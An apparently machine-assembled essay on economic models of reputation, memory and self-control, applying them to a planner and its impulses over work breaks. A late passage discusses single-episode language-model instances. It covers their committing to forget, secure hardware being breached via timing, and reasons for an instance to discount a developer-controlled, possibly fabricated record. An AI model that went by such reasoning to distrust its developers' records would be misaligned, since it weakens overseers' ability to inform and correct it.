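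In Phelan's model, the possibility of a change of planner limits how much one lapse can damage a reputation. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson showed in 2012 that such changes can also protect a patient player's payoff after every history. If the planner changes with probability ρ in each round, and a new planner is committed with probability μ, the planner's reputation never falls below about ρμ. Wolitzky points out that a player's guaranteed payoff at any later date is therefore close to what it would be at the start of a game with an initial reputation of ρμ.

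With the same noisy signs, δ = 0.999, μ = 0.01 and a change of planner about once in a thousand rounds, Mailath and Samuelson's formula guarantees a normal planner an expected payoff of at least 1.56 from any point onwards, however bad its record. The guarantee falls to 1.35 if changes come only once in a million rounds. It disappears if they come once in twenty rounds, because the signs are too noisy for the impulses to learn about one planner before the next takes over.

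Short-lived players may also suspect that the long-lived player is a bad type. In a 2001 paper, Mailath and Samuelson studied a competent firm that wants to show it is not an inept one, which never makes an effort. If types never change, customers may become so sure of a successful firm that one bad result hardly affects their opinion, and the firm then has no reason to keep trying. In the equilibria they focus on, where conduct depends only on reputation and nobody randomises, this eventual loss of incentive means that the firm never makes an effort, even at the start. If competent firms sometimes become inept, customers continue to take bad results seriously, and steady effort is worthwhile as long as its cost is low enough. Mailath and Samuelson call it "seemingly paradoxical" that a firm can gain from its customers' constant fear that it will become inept.

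A version of these models seems plausible for a mind because people do change. After a bad winter, a person's urge to rest might still respond to a week of kept breaks, since a new job or recovery from an illness could really have made her more reliable. On this interpretation, her trust in her own plans lasts because it is never complete.

She might also cause the change herself, by forming the habit she had been imitating. A 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky describes, comes close to this. A firm's quality is either high or low, and it resets at random moments, when it is more likely to become high if the firm is investing. If customers notice only breakthroughs, which prove that quality is high, the firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high, so its reputation moves in cycles. If they notice only breakdowns, which prove that quality is low, the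 firm invests when its reputation is high and stops permanently after a breakdown. Applied to breaks, with the habit in place of quality, the second case would be someone who maintains a good routine for years and abandons it after one conspicuous failure.

### Competition and replacement

If customers can go elsewhere, a firm may keep making an effort even when they have little doubt about it. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) describes models of competition between long-lived players, going back to Hörner (2002), in which a dissatisfied customer can switch to a rival and the appeal of switching depends on the rivals' own records. One bad result may barely change what customers think of a firm and still send them to a competitor that looks equally good, so the firm has a reason to keep up its effort.

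An impulse deals with only one planner, but it may have other sources of rest. If a colleague comes by for coffee every day at three, that break competes, in a sense, with the one a person promises herself. If the urge to rest responds only to the more reliable of the two, her promises have no effect unless she keeps them as reliably as the colleague shows up. This is a loose interpretation, since the colleague isn't trying to compete with her.

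Kartik and colleagues study short-lived players who can dismiss the long-lived one. In each period a voter sees a politician's past performance, a noisy sign of effort, and either keeps him or draws a replacement from a pool. Some politicians always make an effort. The rest are opportunists, who like holding office but would rather shirk. Each replacement has no record, so every dismissal renews the voter's doubt about the politician's type.

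Long-run behavior depends on how easy opportunists are to discipline. If effort is only a small burden, performance reflects it clearly and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always make an effort. But there are also equilibria in which shirking recurs. In these, voters sometimes dismiss a politician whose record makes him more likely than a newcomer to be a good type, because they expect an opportunist with such a record to shirk more than a new one would.

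When opportunists are too hard to discipline fully, the outcome is better in one respect. In every equilibrium of the kind the paper considers, voters eventually dismiss every opportunist and at some point keep a good politician permanently. Effort is then permanent because voters have selected someone good, and it no longer depends on their doubt about the politician's type.

A person can drop one scheme for taking breaks and try another, although impulses can't dismiss a planner. If we treat the schemes as the long-lived players, the selection half of the result carries over fairly well, because someone who drops each scheme when it stops working may end up with one that suits her well enough to last. The discipline half does not carry over, because a scheme gains nothing from being kept.

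## What must a short-lived player know about the past?

The results so far assume that every new impulse sees the whole history of the planner's breaks, or at least a noisy signal of each one. Few customers know that much about a shop, and a passing bout of tiredness probably has access to far less. A shorter record changes what both sides can expect, but doesn't always make them worse off.

### A record that can be cleaned

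Suppose each impulse sees exactly what the planner did in the last *K* rounds but nothing earlier, and doesn't know how many rounds came before. If the only committed type the impulses consider never skips a break, a full record would show that a planner who skipped even one isn't that type. With the limited record, the planner can clear its visible record by keeping the next *K* breaks.

This gives a normal planner a reason to build up a good record, exploit it by skipping a break, and start again. *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games* (Sperisen, 2015) reports that Liu and Skrzypacz found such cycles in a 2014 model and called them "riding of reputation bubbles". An impulse that sees a skip three rounds back knows for certain that the planner is normal, but it also knows that the planner is repairing its record, so it has reason to expect the break. The impulse most at risk is one that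 sees a spotless record, since the planner may be about to exploit that record by skipping the break.

A record with no skips can still be worth trusting if it is long enough. Each skip stays visible for the next *K* rounds, so the planner can skip after a clean record at most once in *K* + 1 rounds. Suppose the impulses give a committed planner a probability of 0.01. An impulse that sees no skips then compares that 0.01 with a probability of at most 0.99/(*K* + 1) that the planner is normal and about to skip. The break is at least as likely as not once *K* + 1 reaches 99. So with a memory of about a hundred rounds, in a game likely to last far longer, a planner that always sets aside the break loses at most the first hundred rounds. This guarantees it about 1.81 at δ = 0.999, but only 0.73 at δ = 0.99, which is too low to be useful.

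Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2022) describes a bound of the same form, which Liu and Skrzypacz proved for equilibria in which behaviour doesn't depend on the date. Their bound holds after every history because even a planner with a terrible record needs at most *K* breaks to get a clean one.

Learning about the past may also take effort or money. Liu (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, studies customers who must pay to see a firm's past behaviour. The firm builds its reputation until its last bad act is further back than any customer will pay to look, then exploits the customers who trust it most. The working paper of the same title (Liu, 2006) found that customers randomise how much information they buy, because the firm would have to behave well if every customer looked far back, making the information a waste of money, but would have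 no reason to behave well if none looked.

### Why a shorter memory can help the impulses

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2024) studies memories as short as one round. Each short-lived player sees how many times the patient player took each action in the last *K* rounds, but not in what order. Pei assumes that the patient player loses less by making an effort when the other player trusts it. The break game narrowly fails this condition, because a break lowers the planner's payoff by 1 whether or not the impulse waits. The game would meet the condition if the planner's payoff at Hs were −½ instead of 0. This change is plausible, since a real break on top of a distracted rest takes up even more of the afternoon.

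With this change, a patient planner gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium, even if *K* is 1. The proof shows that the planner never finds it worthwhile both to skip a break when its record is good and to repair the record afterwards.

When *K* is 1, the next impulse sees only whether the planner kept or skipped the current break. Keeping it always brings the same later benefit, a record of H instead of L. So if the planner skips the break when its record is H and keeps it when its record is L, it must give up at least as much by keeping the break at H as at L. But the planner gives up less by keeping a break when the impulse is likelier to wait, so impulses would have to be no likelier to wait after H than after L. A record of H would then be worth nothing, and the planner would have no reason to repair its record.

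The planner can therefore spoil a good record at most once in the game. An impulse that sees a kept break but doesn't know the date thinks the planner is very unlikely to spoil the record in this round, so it waits.

The argument fails at the original payoffs because keeping a break lowers the planner's current payoff by the same amount whatever the impulse does. Suppose an impulse waits with probability 1/(2δ) if it saw a kept break and otherwise rests at once. Keeping a break then lowers the planner's current payoff by 1 and brings a later gain worth exactly 1, so the planner is indifferent. It can then keep about half its breaks, which gives the impulses no reason to change their behaviour, and its payoff is only 1. Changing one cell of the payoff table by half a point rules this out.

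More surprisingly, Pei shows that the short-lived players get close to their highest feasible payoff in every equilibrium if and only if their memory length *K* is below some cutoff. When memory is longer, more of them see a lapse by the long-lived player, but each has less reason to react to it.

Suppose *K* is 10 and the planner skips every tenth break. Each impulse sees one skip in the last ten rounds, so it knows that the planner is normal. But it can't tell when the skip happened, so it puts the chance of another skip now at about one in ten and waits. The planner averages 2.1, more than it would get by keeping every break, and the impulses average 2.7 instead of 3. If the impulses could see the order of the rounds, one that saw a skip exactly ten rounds back would know that the next was due and would rest at once. When *K* is 1, an impulse that follows a skip sees only that skip, so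 the planner can't rely on earlier kept breaks to offset it.

### Copying the last impulse

Giving short-lived players more information can also hurt the long-lived player. In Pei's 2022 model, each consumer sees the seller's last few actions and the previous consumer's choice. If consumers think a committed seller is unlikely enough, some equilibria give even a very patient seller only the payoff it would get if consumers didn't trust it at all.

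Pei's main example covers the original break game, up to a change of scale, so his equilibrium carries over when *K* is 1, the initial reputation is at most 1/9 and δ is at least ½. Each impulse responds to what happened one round earlier:

| Last round | Chance that the next impulse waits | At δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Break skipped, impulse had rested at once | 0 | 0 |
| Break kept, impulse had rested at once | (1 − δ)/δ | about 1% |
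| Break skipped, impulse had waited | 1 − (1 − δ)/δ | about 99% |
| Break kept, impulse had waited | 1 | 100% |

The first impulse rests at once, and later ones nearly always copy their predecessor. At δ = 0.99, a planner that sets aside every break therefore faces about a hundred rounds of distrust on average, after which every impulse waits. The planner gets 0 in each round of distrust and 2 in every round after that, which is worth exactly 1 to it. At δ = 0.999 the distrust lasts about a thousand rounds, so the planner gains nothing from being more patient.

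The impulses have no reason to break the pattern. After a kept break that the previous impulse didn't wait for, a normal planner skips just often enough that the total chance of a break is one half, so resting at once is as good as waiting. One kept break is also weak evidence of a committed planner when normal planners keep about half of theirs. Pei shows that if the seller always makes the effort, consumers don't settle on permanent distrust in any equilibrium, so the damage comes from the delay in gaining their trust.

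A direct clue about the current round can prevent this. In a version where consumers see all their predecessors' choices, Pei proves that the patient seller is guaranteed its Stackelberg payoff if and only if consumers sometimes get a private signal that is overwhelmingly more likely when the seller makes an effort. For a tired person, the sound of the kettle might be enough. Without such a clue, an urge that is strong mainly because she gave in to the previous urge would respond very slowly to a better record of breaks.

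### Records that fade with age

Customers often learn about a shop by word of mouth, and they are more likely to hear about recent events. Sperisen models this by letting each customer see the last round with probability λ, the one before it with probability λ², and so on. When λ is low enough, the long-lived player ignores its reputation and plays each round as if it were the only one. This holds for any game in which the long-lived player has a strictly dominant action, as the planner does in the break game.

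The threshold is easy to find if impulses see only the planner's actions. Skipping a break gains the planner 1. Each later impulse that learns of the skip can cost it at most 2, by resting at once instead of waiting. The planner's total loss is therefore at most

$$2\left(\delta\lambda+\delta^2\lambda^2+\cdots\right)=\frac{2\delta\lambda}{1-\delta\lambda},$$

which is less than 1 whenever δλ is below one third. However patient the planner is, it will skip every break if λ is less than one third. At that value, each round comes to the attention of half a later impulse on average, the same threshold that Sperisen gives for a patient mechanic. He thinks many real cases of word of mouth may be too weak to affect a firm's conduct.

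Even then, the record can help the short-lived players. If λ is just under one third, about 44 per cent of impulses in a long game see at least one earlier round. A normal planner always skips the break, so an impulse that sees a kept break knows that the planner is committed. It therefore waits and gets 3, while an uninformed impulse facing the same planner gets 2.

Sperisen himself studied the mechanic who does needless tune-ups to avoid looking dishonest. If motorists have short memories, he may not need to. With the numbers used earlier, motorists stop hiring him only after eight new engines in a row. If they can see only his last seven repairs, no record looks bad enough to drive them away, so he can always do the right repair. But motorists also learn too little to avoid a dishonest mechanic.

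A long but limited memory doesn't help if the mechanic is patient and motorists can see whether earlier motorists hired him. Motorists who saw too many new engines stay away. Later motorists can no longer see the engines, but they see that nobody hired him and stay away too. Sperisen calls this an "echo", and it can prolong the effect of the first few rounds indefinitely.

### Forgetting as protection

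A reputation can also be a threat, like the chain store's reputation for being ready to fight. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that such a threat can't wear down a player who forgets. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves its user aware of having taken it.

In their bargaining example, a carpet is worth 12,000 dollars to a buyer and 2,000 to the vendor. The vendor asks 10,000 and the buyer offers 4,000. Each suspects, with probability π, that the other is stubborn and will never move. Whoever gives in gains 2,000, and the other gains 8,000. A flexible buyer or vendor therefore pretends to be stubborn for a while and gives in at a random moment. The probability that either has given in by time *t* is

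$$F(t)=1-e^{-\beta t/3},$$

where β measures how quickly delay eats into the value of a deal. The 3 comes from the payoffs. Waiting costs β times the 2,000 that a player could have now, and it pays only if the other gives in, which brings an extra 6,000. The two balance when the other side gives in at a rate of β/3.

Suppose π is 0.05 and β is 0.5 an hour. With each hour of silence, the probability that the other side is stubborn rises, from 5 per cent at the start to about 14 per cent after six hours and 37 per cent after twelve. It reaches 100 per cent after about eighteen hours, because any flexible player has given in by then. Since each flexible player is indifferent between waiting and giving in at once, neither expects more than 2,000 from a sale that creates 10,000 between them, and most of the rest is lost to delay.

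Now suppose the buyer takes the pill in front of the vendor and keeps forgetting how long he has been at the bazaar. The vendor's silence no longer accumulates as evidence that he is stubborn. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the buyer never raises his offer, and the flexible vendor accepts 4,000 at once because he sees no point in waiting. The buyer gains 8,000 unless the vendor is stubborn, in which case there is no sale.

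They don't show that this is the only equilibrium, and the buyer's part in it is questionable. He has forgotten the time, but he knows he is still bargaining. If a flexible vendor would have accepted at once, he could infer that this one is probably stubborn and that he should pay 10,000. The pill makes his behaviour constant over time, but not necessarily firm. The example works best if the buyer can also hold to a plan he made before taking the pill.

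Forgetting the past may not protect a player if others remember it and the threat is meant to frighten them. In another of their examples, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten later ones. An owner who alone forgets the murders gains nothing, because the gang would still kill him for a low offer to warn the rest. If all the owners forget and the gang knows this, it accepts low offers because a murder would frighten nobody.

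The long-lived player, too, can gain by forgetting. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop meets the same customer on two days and knows only that he values the goods at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the shop remembers a purchase, it will double the price from 0.3 to 0.6 the next day, so a customer who values the goods at 0.5 doesn't buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price on the second. The shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it forgets who the customer is, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5.

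In the break game, forgetting would hurt the impulses, because the record gives them a reason to trust the planner. Without it, each impulse would rest at once and get 1. A daily craving that might never relent is more like the carpet vendor. A person who counts the days she has resisted may take the craving's persistence as evidence that it will outlast her. If she treated each day's craving as the first, its persistence could not discourage her, but she would also not notice if it were weakening.

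### What record could an impulse have?

An impulse might draw on the person's ordinary memory. When she is tired, for example, she might recall that the last three breaks happened and find it easier to resist the urge to pick up her phone. This comes closest to the models above, since her memory is limited and recalling the past takes some effort. It is most plausible for slow urges that leave time for thought.

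An urge's strength could instead reflect the past through a learned expectation, *e*, between 0 and 1. After each round, *e* moves a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards 1 if the break came and towards 0 if it didn't. The urge waits whenever *e* is at least one half, without reasoning about the planner's type or motives.

If *a* is one fifth, the planner can exploit the impulses. Once *e* is high enough, it can repeat the cycle keep, skip, keep, keep, skip. *e* then stays between about 0.51 and 0.69, so the impulses always wait. The planner averages 2.4, more than the cap of 2 that applies when strategic impulses know its motives, and the impulses average 1.8. If *a* is above one half, one skip pushes *e* below one half and one kept break restores it. Skipping brings the planner 3 and then at most 1 each time until it keeps another break, so a planner with δ above one half does best by keeping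 every break. The impulses then get 3 each time. Impulses with shorter memories do better, as in Pei's model, although here the impulses don't work out the chance of a skip.

Some drives may have no access to a record. If tiredness is one of them, the planner can't build a reputation with it, even if the person remembers every break perfectly, because her memory affects the game only if it changes the urge.

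### When the planner keeps the record

Even a record that looks complete is open to doubt if the party it describes can edit it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies sellers who can erase bad reviews for less than it costs to supply good products. Some sellers are honest, always supply good products and never erase anything. The rest are opportunists. Buyers see the remaining reviews but don't know how many were erased or how old the seller is.

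The break game is one of the games he covers. Suppose 99 planners in 100 are honest and the rest are opportunists, which skip every break and erase the evidence, so their records are always empty. Planners last a thousand rounds on average, and an honest planner's record is empty only in its first round. An impulse that sees an empty record is therefore facing an opportunist about nine times in ten.

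An opportunist could earn trust by keeping breaks until it had a long good record, and Pei finds that it does so with some probability in every equilibrium. But it can also skip a break and erase the skip, which leaves its record unchanged, so it will keep breaks only if its prospects improve quickly with each one. They can't improve quickly for very long, which limits how long a record an opportunist would build. The longer planners last, the more old opportunists there are with short records, and the longer the record needed to dispel suspicion. When planners last long enough, these requirements conflict. The opportunist then has to give itself away early most of the time, and its payoff falls to nearly 1. The impulses do almost as well as they would if they knew each planner's type.

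### Processes that run for one episode

Schlegel and Sun propose their pill with language models in mind. People can't choose what to forget, but an instance (one run of a model on one body of text) keeps nothing afterwards unless someone saves a record. They suggest that several instances could each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks and commit to forgetting the exchange. Secure hardware could prove to outsiders which program ran and that it deleted the information. They acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

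An instance that runs for one task resembles a short-lived player, but a short life doesn't settle what it cares about. Suppose a developer promises to do something after the episode in return for an effort that costs the instance *k* now. If the instance values the promised outcome at *R*, believes with probability *p* that the developer will deliver, and gives later events a weight *w*, the promise can move it only if

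$$w\,p\,R\ \ge\ k .$$

A good record can raise *p*. But if *w* is zero, the instance doesn't care about later events, so only something that happens within the episode can influence it, however good the record or large the reward. If the instance does care about later events, the prospect of a payment can influence it even if it will no longer be running when the payment comes. Strotz's brothers are an example, since each cared about the next.

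The record of the developer's past conduct has to reach the instance somehow. The developer could place it in the text the instance reads, or in a memory that carries notes between sessions. It could also include accounts of that conduct in the model's training data. This training would leave something like a learned expectation, and the instance might have no way to look up the cases behind it.

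In each of these cases the developer may control the record, much as Pei's sellers do. It may also be able to invent entries, which those sellers can't. An instance that understood this would have reason to discount a spotless record, especially if it had no independent source to check the record against. Records kept by outsiders would be better evidence, provided the developer couldn't choose which of them the instance saw.

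## Does a planner govern impulses by reputation or by direct control?

In the models so far, the planner can influence an impulse only by changing what it expects. In most economic models of self-control, the planner can act more directly, by changing what the impulse wants at that moment or by putting the temptation out of reach. These methods work even if the impulse knows nothing about the planner's record, so a reputation would be of no use.

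### One planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler model a person who has to spread her income over *T* periods. A different "doer" controls the spending in each period. Doer *t* cares only about its own spending $c_t$, which gives it utility $Z_t(c_t)$, and it always wants to spend more. The planner spends nothing, and its utility $V(Z_1,\dots,Z_T)$ depends on the utility of every doer. The doers are in conflict only because they share a budget. If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against all future income and spend it all.

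The planner's first instrument is a parameter $\theta_t$ that changes the doer's utility directly. Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of it as guilt. More guilt makes the doer want to spend less but also enjoy its spending less. They assume the planner can't make a doer content with less without reducing its pleasure.

For example, suppose a person has 100 dollars to last two days. Spending *c* dollars gives that day's doer 2√*c* units of utility, guilt subtracts θ*c*, and the planner adds up the two days. Without guilt, the first doer spends everything and the total is 20, whereas an even split would give 28.3. With guilt, the first doer stops at 1/θ² dollars, where guilt removes half its utility. The second doer needs no guilt because nothing comes after it. The planner does best by making the first doer feel guilty enough to stop at 20 dollars, leaving 80 for the second and raising the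 total to 22.4. The first day's allowance is so small because guilt halves the utility of spending it.

The second instrument is a rule that limits the doer's choices. If an annuity paid out 50 dollars a day and nobody would lend her more, she would get the full 28.3 without guilt. Rules have other drawbacks, which Shefrin and Thaler explain by comparing a person to a bank. An owner who makes loans himself can rely on his own judgement. Once he hires a loan officer who doesn't share in the profits, he may prefer a fixed scoring formula, even if the officer is just as skilled. He can also combine the formula with the officer's judgement, for example by leaving only borderline applications to the officer, or let the officer decide but forbid loans to the officer's friends.

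People use similar mixtures. Some refuse to borrow except for a house or a car. Others won't spend their savings and instead borrow against them at a higher interest rate than the savings earn. This seems rational only if they value the rule against spending savings more than the extra interest they pay. An outside body, such as a pension plan, can enforce a rule. This takes little willpower, but it may cost money and allows few exceptions. A self-enforced rule is cheaper and more flexible, but something has to make today's doer obey it.

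When the planner leaves the doer free to choose, any reward or penalty has to come while that doer still exists. Shefrin and Thaler mention a drug that makes alcoholics ill as soon as they drink. They also describe college basketball players who signed professional contracts before graduating and asked for a large bonus payable on graduation. Without the bonus, a degree would have brought them little until their playing careers ended.

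### Turning the game into one decision

Fudenberg and Levine generalized this kind of model in 2006. In each round, the planner first chooses a level and kind of self-control, *r*, which changes the current impulse's preferences. The impulse sees *r* and then chooses an action, *a*. Only *a* affects the outside world. Exercising control lowers the payoffs of both the planner and the impulse. The planner can't fix its choices for the whole game in advance, so it faces the same problem again in each round.

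The planner wants the impulses to do well and differs from them only in caring about later ones. Let *u*(*r*, *a*) be the payoff in a round, with *r* = 0 meaning no control. For any action the planner might want, it can look for all the forms of control that would make the impulse choose that action, and pick the cheapest. The cost of getting action *a* is then

$$C(a)=u(0,a)-\max_{r\,:\,a\ \text{is the impulse's best action}}u(r,a).$$

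The impulse's preferred action costs nothing and every other action has a positive price. From here on we can leave the impulse out. The planner behaves as if it chose the actions itself and paid for them, so as to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\,\big[u(0,a_t)-C(a_t)\big].$$

Payoffs and costs may also depend on circumstances that earlier actions have changed, such as the person's wealth. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of the game match the solutions of this single decision problem, provided that each impulse always maximizes its own payoff. The proof requires that the planner can induce any action through some form of control, and that when an impulse is indifferent between actions, the planner can make it choose any of them at negligible cost.

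In the economic applications studied with the direct-control model, the decision problem has only one solution for almost all parameter values. The break game has equilibria that give a patient planner any payoff from 1 to 2, because impulses that expect a break behave differently from impulses that don't. In the direct-control model, the impulse's expectations make no difference because the planner has already moved.

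Reputation therefore has no effect in this model. An impulse chooses the same action whether it believes that the planner almost always resists or almost never does. A year of successful restraint doesn't make the next impulse any easier to control. Fudenberg and Levine also assume that past control has no direct effect on later circumstances, which rules out a planner that finds control easier with practice.

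### Ten now or fifteen later

Suppose a person can have 10 units of pleasure now or 15 in the next period, and δ is 0.95. The planner values the later reward at 0.95 × 15, or 14.25. The current impulse will be gone by then, so waiting costs it all 10 units. If control costs γ for each unit of present pleasure forgone, the planner resists when

$$14.25-10\gamma>10,$$

which means when γ is below 0.425.

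At γ = 0.6, the person takes the 10 because the planner allows it, not because the impulse overpowers the planner. Resisting would have meant giving up 6 to gain only 4.25.

If she can make a binding choice between the same two rewards one period earlier, the impulse in that period gets nothing from either, so choosing the later one has no control cost. The rewards are then worth 9.5 and about 13.5 to the planner, who commits to the larger one. Commitment also helps a person with γ = 0.2, who would have resisted anyway, because it spares her a control cost of 2.

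She seems to change her mind as the smaller reward gets close. Strotz's analysis would attribute this to a discount rate that changes with delay. In the dual-self model, δ is constant and the planner's ranking never changes, but the utility she loses to self-control when acting on that ranking rises from zero to 10γ.

Fudenberg and Levine apply this to saving by dividing each period into a visit to a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and a visit to a nightclub. Suppose δ = 0.95, γ = 0.4 and utility is the logarithm of spending. If the impulse could reach all of a consumer's money, the planner would let it spend about 6.9 per cent of her wealth each period, because holding it to less would take too much control. With the bank, she withdraws 5 per cent, the amount the planner wants her to spend, and the impulse spends all of it without the planner having to restrain it.

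This arrangement covers only the money she planned for. If she unexpectedly receives cash at the nightclub, the formula implies that she will spend all of it if it is no more than γ times the cash she brought. If she brought 300 dollars, she would spend any windfall up to 120 dollars that evening and save part of anything larger. If the same 120 dollars had turned up in her bank account, she would have saved nearly all of it.

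Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, redefine pocket cash as the amount the short-run self feels entitled to spend, rather than literal cash. A person might limit this amount with a mental rule, such as spending at most a hundred dollars at the nightclub. This definition lets the model fit people who carry credit cards, but the model assumes that the impulse will respect the limit. An impulse can't spend cash that is in the bank, but it could ignore a mental rule, so the model may leave out the cost of enforcing such a rule rather than eliminate it.

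### When resisting twice as much costs more than twice as much

In the example, the cost of self-control rises by the same amount with each unit of forgone pleasure. The 2006 paper already argued that this cost should be convex, meaning that each further unit is harder to give up than the last. It based this partly on evidence that people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy. The 2011 paper works out the implications for choices under risk.

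Suppose the cost of forgoing *x* units is 0.03*x*². Giving up 10 now for 15 later gains 4.25 and costs 3, so the planner resists. If both rewards double, to 20 now or 30 later, resisting gains 8.5 but costs 12, so she gives in. Now suppose that whichever of the doubled rewards she picks, she has only an even chance of receiving it. The expected gain and the expected pleasure forgone both fall by half, to 4.25 and 10, but the cost falls to a quarter, from 12 to 3, so she resists again.

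With linear costs, the even chance would have made no difference, because it would have halved both the gain and the cost. Fudenberg and Levine use the convex version to explain the Allais paradox, in which people prefer a safe prize to a gamble but switch to the riskier option when the chance of winning either prize is cut by the same proportion. The small chance makes the safe prize less tempting, so the planner's preferences have more influence on the choice. The model also predicts that such switches disappear when the prizes are far enough in the future, since a distant prize creates no temptation.

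Convex costs of self-control imply that large sums are harder to resist than small ones, but people tend to act more patiently when more money is at stake. Fudenberg and Levine think this is because people keep money in separate mental accounts and don't consume it at once, but they had not worked out that explanation.

### Selves that last longer than a period

In the example, the planner has to make the free commitment at least one full period ahead, because a later commitment would save nothing. Its value therefore depends on how long a period lasts, which is only a modelling choice.

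The 2012 paper removes this problem by having the impulse weight the next period by δμ, which is 0.57 with the μ of 0.6 used earlier. The impulse now values the 15 units next period at 8.55, so it loses only 1.45 by waiting instead of 10. The impulse one period earlier, which previously lost nothing from a commitment, now loses 0.57 × 1.45, or about 0.83, after discounting.

In general, the cost of committing *n* periods ahead is μⁿ times the cost of resisting when the time comes, with both valued at the same date. With μ = 0.6, that is 60 per cent for one period and 36 per cent for two. If a one-hour period is split into two half-hours, the factor for each half-hour becomes √0.6, or about 0.77, and the cost of committing an hour ahead is still 60 per cent of the cost of resisting. The cost of committing one second ahead is almost the same as the cost of resisting.

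A recurring temptation is harder to deal with than one that a single refusal ends. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a bottle of wine that will still be there tomorrow if the planner doesn't drink it tonight. With the values above and linear costs, the total cost of refusing it every night forever is 8.6 times the cost of one refusal that settles the matter. She may therefore drink the wine even though she would have refused it if it were offered only once. Her best plan might be to give the bottle away, if she can get the current impulse to agree.

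Convex costs create their own timing problem. Using the cost 0.03*x*² again, if the impulse is wholly myopic, as in the original example, and two offers of 10 now or 15 later arrive together, resisting one costs 3 but resisting both costs 12. The planner therefore resists one and accepts the other. If the offers arrive a moment apart, in different periods, each refusal costs only 3 and the planner resists both. A moment's delay should not matter that much. Fudenberg and Levine therefore add a stock of willpower that each act of control depletes and that refills over time. If the stock has had no time to refill, the second refusal costs 9 instead of 3, and the planner makes the same choice as when the offers arrive together.

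With the stock, the past matters again, but in the opposite way to reputation. A planner with a good reputation has an easier time after a run of kept promises, while a planner that relies on willpower has a harder time after a run of refusals, at least until the stock recovers. (The 2012 paper considers the possibility that willpower improves with training, but leaves it out of the main model.)

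### Control as a switch

Benhabib and Bisin (2004), in *Modelling Internal Commitment Mechanisms and Self-Control*, describe control as something a person either uses or doesn't. An automatic process pushes her towards overspending, and a controlled process can override it by keeping a saving goal in mind. Holding the goal in mind takes attention, at a fixed cost *b*. Control takes over when the expected gain from following the goal is greater than *b*. In the example of 10 now or 15 later, the gain is 4.25, so she resists if *b* is less than that. Because the cost doesn't depend on how much pleasure she gives up, raising the stakes has a different effect from the one in Fudenberg and Levine's models:

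| Cost of resisting | 10 now or 15 later | 20 now or 30 later |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear, 0.3 per unit forgone** | resists | resists |
| **Convex, 0.03*x*²** | resists | gives in |
| **Fixed, *b* = 5** | gives in | resists |

In Benhabib and Bisin's saving model, a person who faces larger temptations likewise uses control more often. But she also sets a less ambitious saving goal, because she knows she will give in to some later temptations. The automatic process need not be myopic, since it can respond to expectations about later behaviour. Benhabib and Bisin suggest, for example, that it might behave as it would in a game where control was impossible. Fudenberg and Levine object that it is hard to see how the process would learn to play that game when the person is actually playing one where control sometimes works.

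In Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo's 2008 model, as Fudenberg and Levine describe it, the planner doesn't know how unpleasant the impulse finds work, and this explains why people consume more when they work more. Suppose an hour of work lowers the impulse's utility by 1 unit on a good day and 3 on a bad one. If the planner asked which kind of day it was, the impulse would always claim it was a bad one. The planner can instead offer a choice between four hours of work and seven hours followed by a treat that adds 6 units. The three extra hours take away 3 units on a good day and 9 on a bad one, so the impulse chooses the long day only when work is easy. Fudenberg and Levine suspect that hidden information isn't needed to explain the pattern. If control costs are convex, a planner that makes the impulse work more will also let it consume more, to avoid demanding too much restraint at once.

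### Who put the planner in charge?

All these models start with a part of the mind that is already patient and has some power over the other parts. One could object that this assumes what a theory of self-control should explain. Saying that part of a person wants to resist a cigarette, and can, doesn't help much to explain why she resists it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie rejects the idea of a governing faculty for this kind of reason.

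Shefrin and Thaler offer one reason for positing a planner. They imagine a man who at three in the afternoon would rather have fish for dinner, but who always prefers meat at dinner time. If he knows this and shops at three, he has to choose between the two preferences, and the fact that they differ doesn't by itself give the earlier one authority over the later. Yet Strotz clearly thought that a person who locks away her savings is protecting her real interests. Shefrin and Thaler argue that Strotz was relying on his own judgement about which preferences were right, and that the planner puts this judgement inside the person, where it can influence what she does.

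This is a good argument that a model of self-control needs some ranking of the person's conflicting preferences. But it doesn't show that one lasting part of her holds that ranking, or explain how that part gained any power.

Benhabib and Bisin answer a different version of the objection, that the planner is a little person inside the head. They point out that the theories of cognitive control they draw on do not require a "self" or "homunculus". In these theories, control depends on how strongly two processes are active, and a mechanism that has learned which rewards tend to follow each process adjusts their strength. Some of the evidence for this comes from brain imaging. But the mechanism still compares rewards using a fixed and fairly patient discount rate, and the goal it protects is the plan that a patient person would make. Benhabib and Bisin explain how a brain might carry out that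 plan without an inner person, but they assume the patience behind it.

A modeller can also reply that every theory needs assumptions. By assuming a planner, Fudenberg and Levine get definite predictions about saving, risk and delay from a few parameters. In their 2011 paper, they fit most of the data they consider with an annual interest rate of 1 to 7 per cent and an impulse with a one-day horizon. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it gives less support to the claim that the mind contains a planner, since a single decision-maker who found temptation equally hard to resist would behave identically.

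### When an impulse has to trust the planner again

In the example of the long day's work, the treat comes after the work, when the planner already has what it wanted and could cancel the treat. An impulse that foresaw this would choose the short day even when work was easy. Direct control is enough when everything that matters to the impulse is settled before it acts. If the impulse's best action depends on something the planner will do later in the same episode, the planner needs the impulse to trust it.

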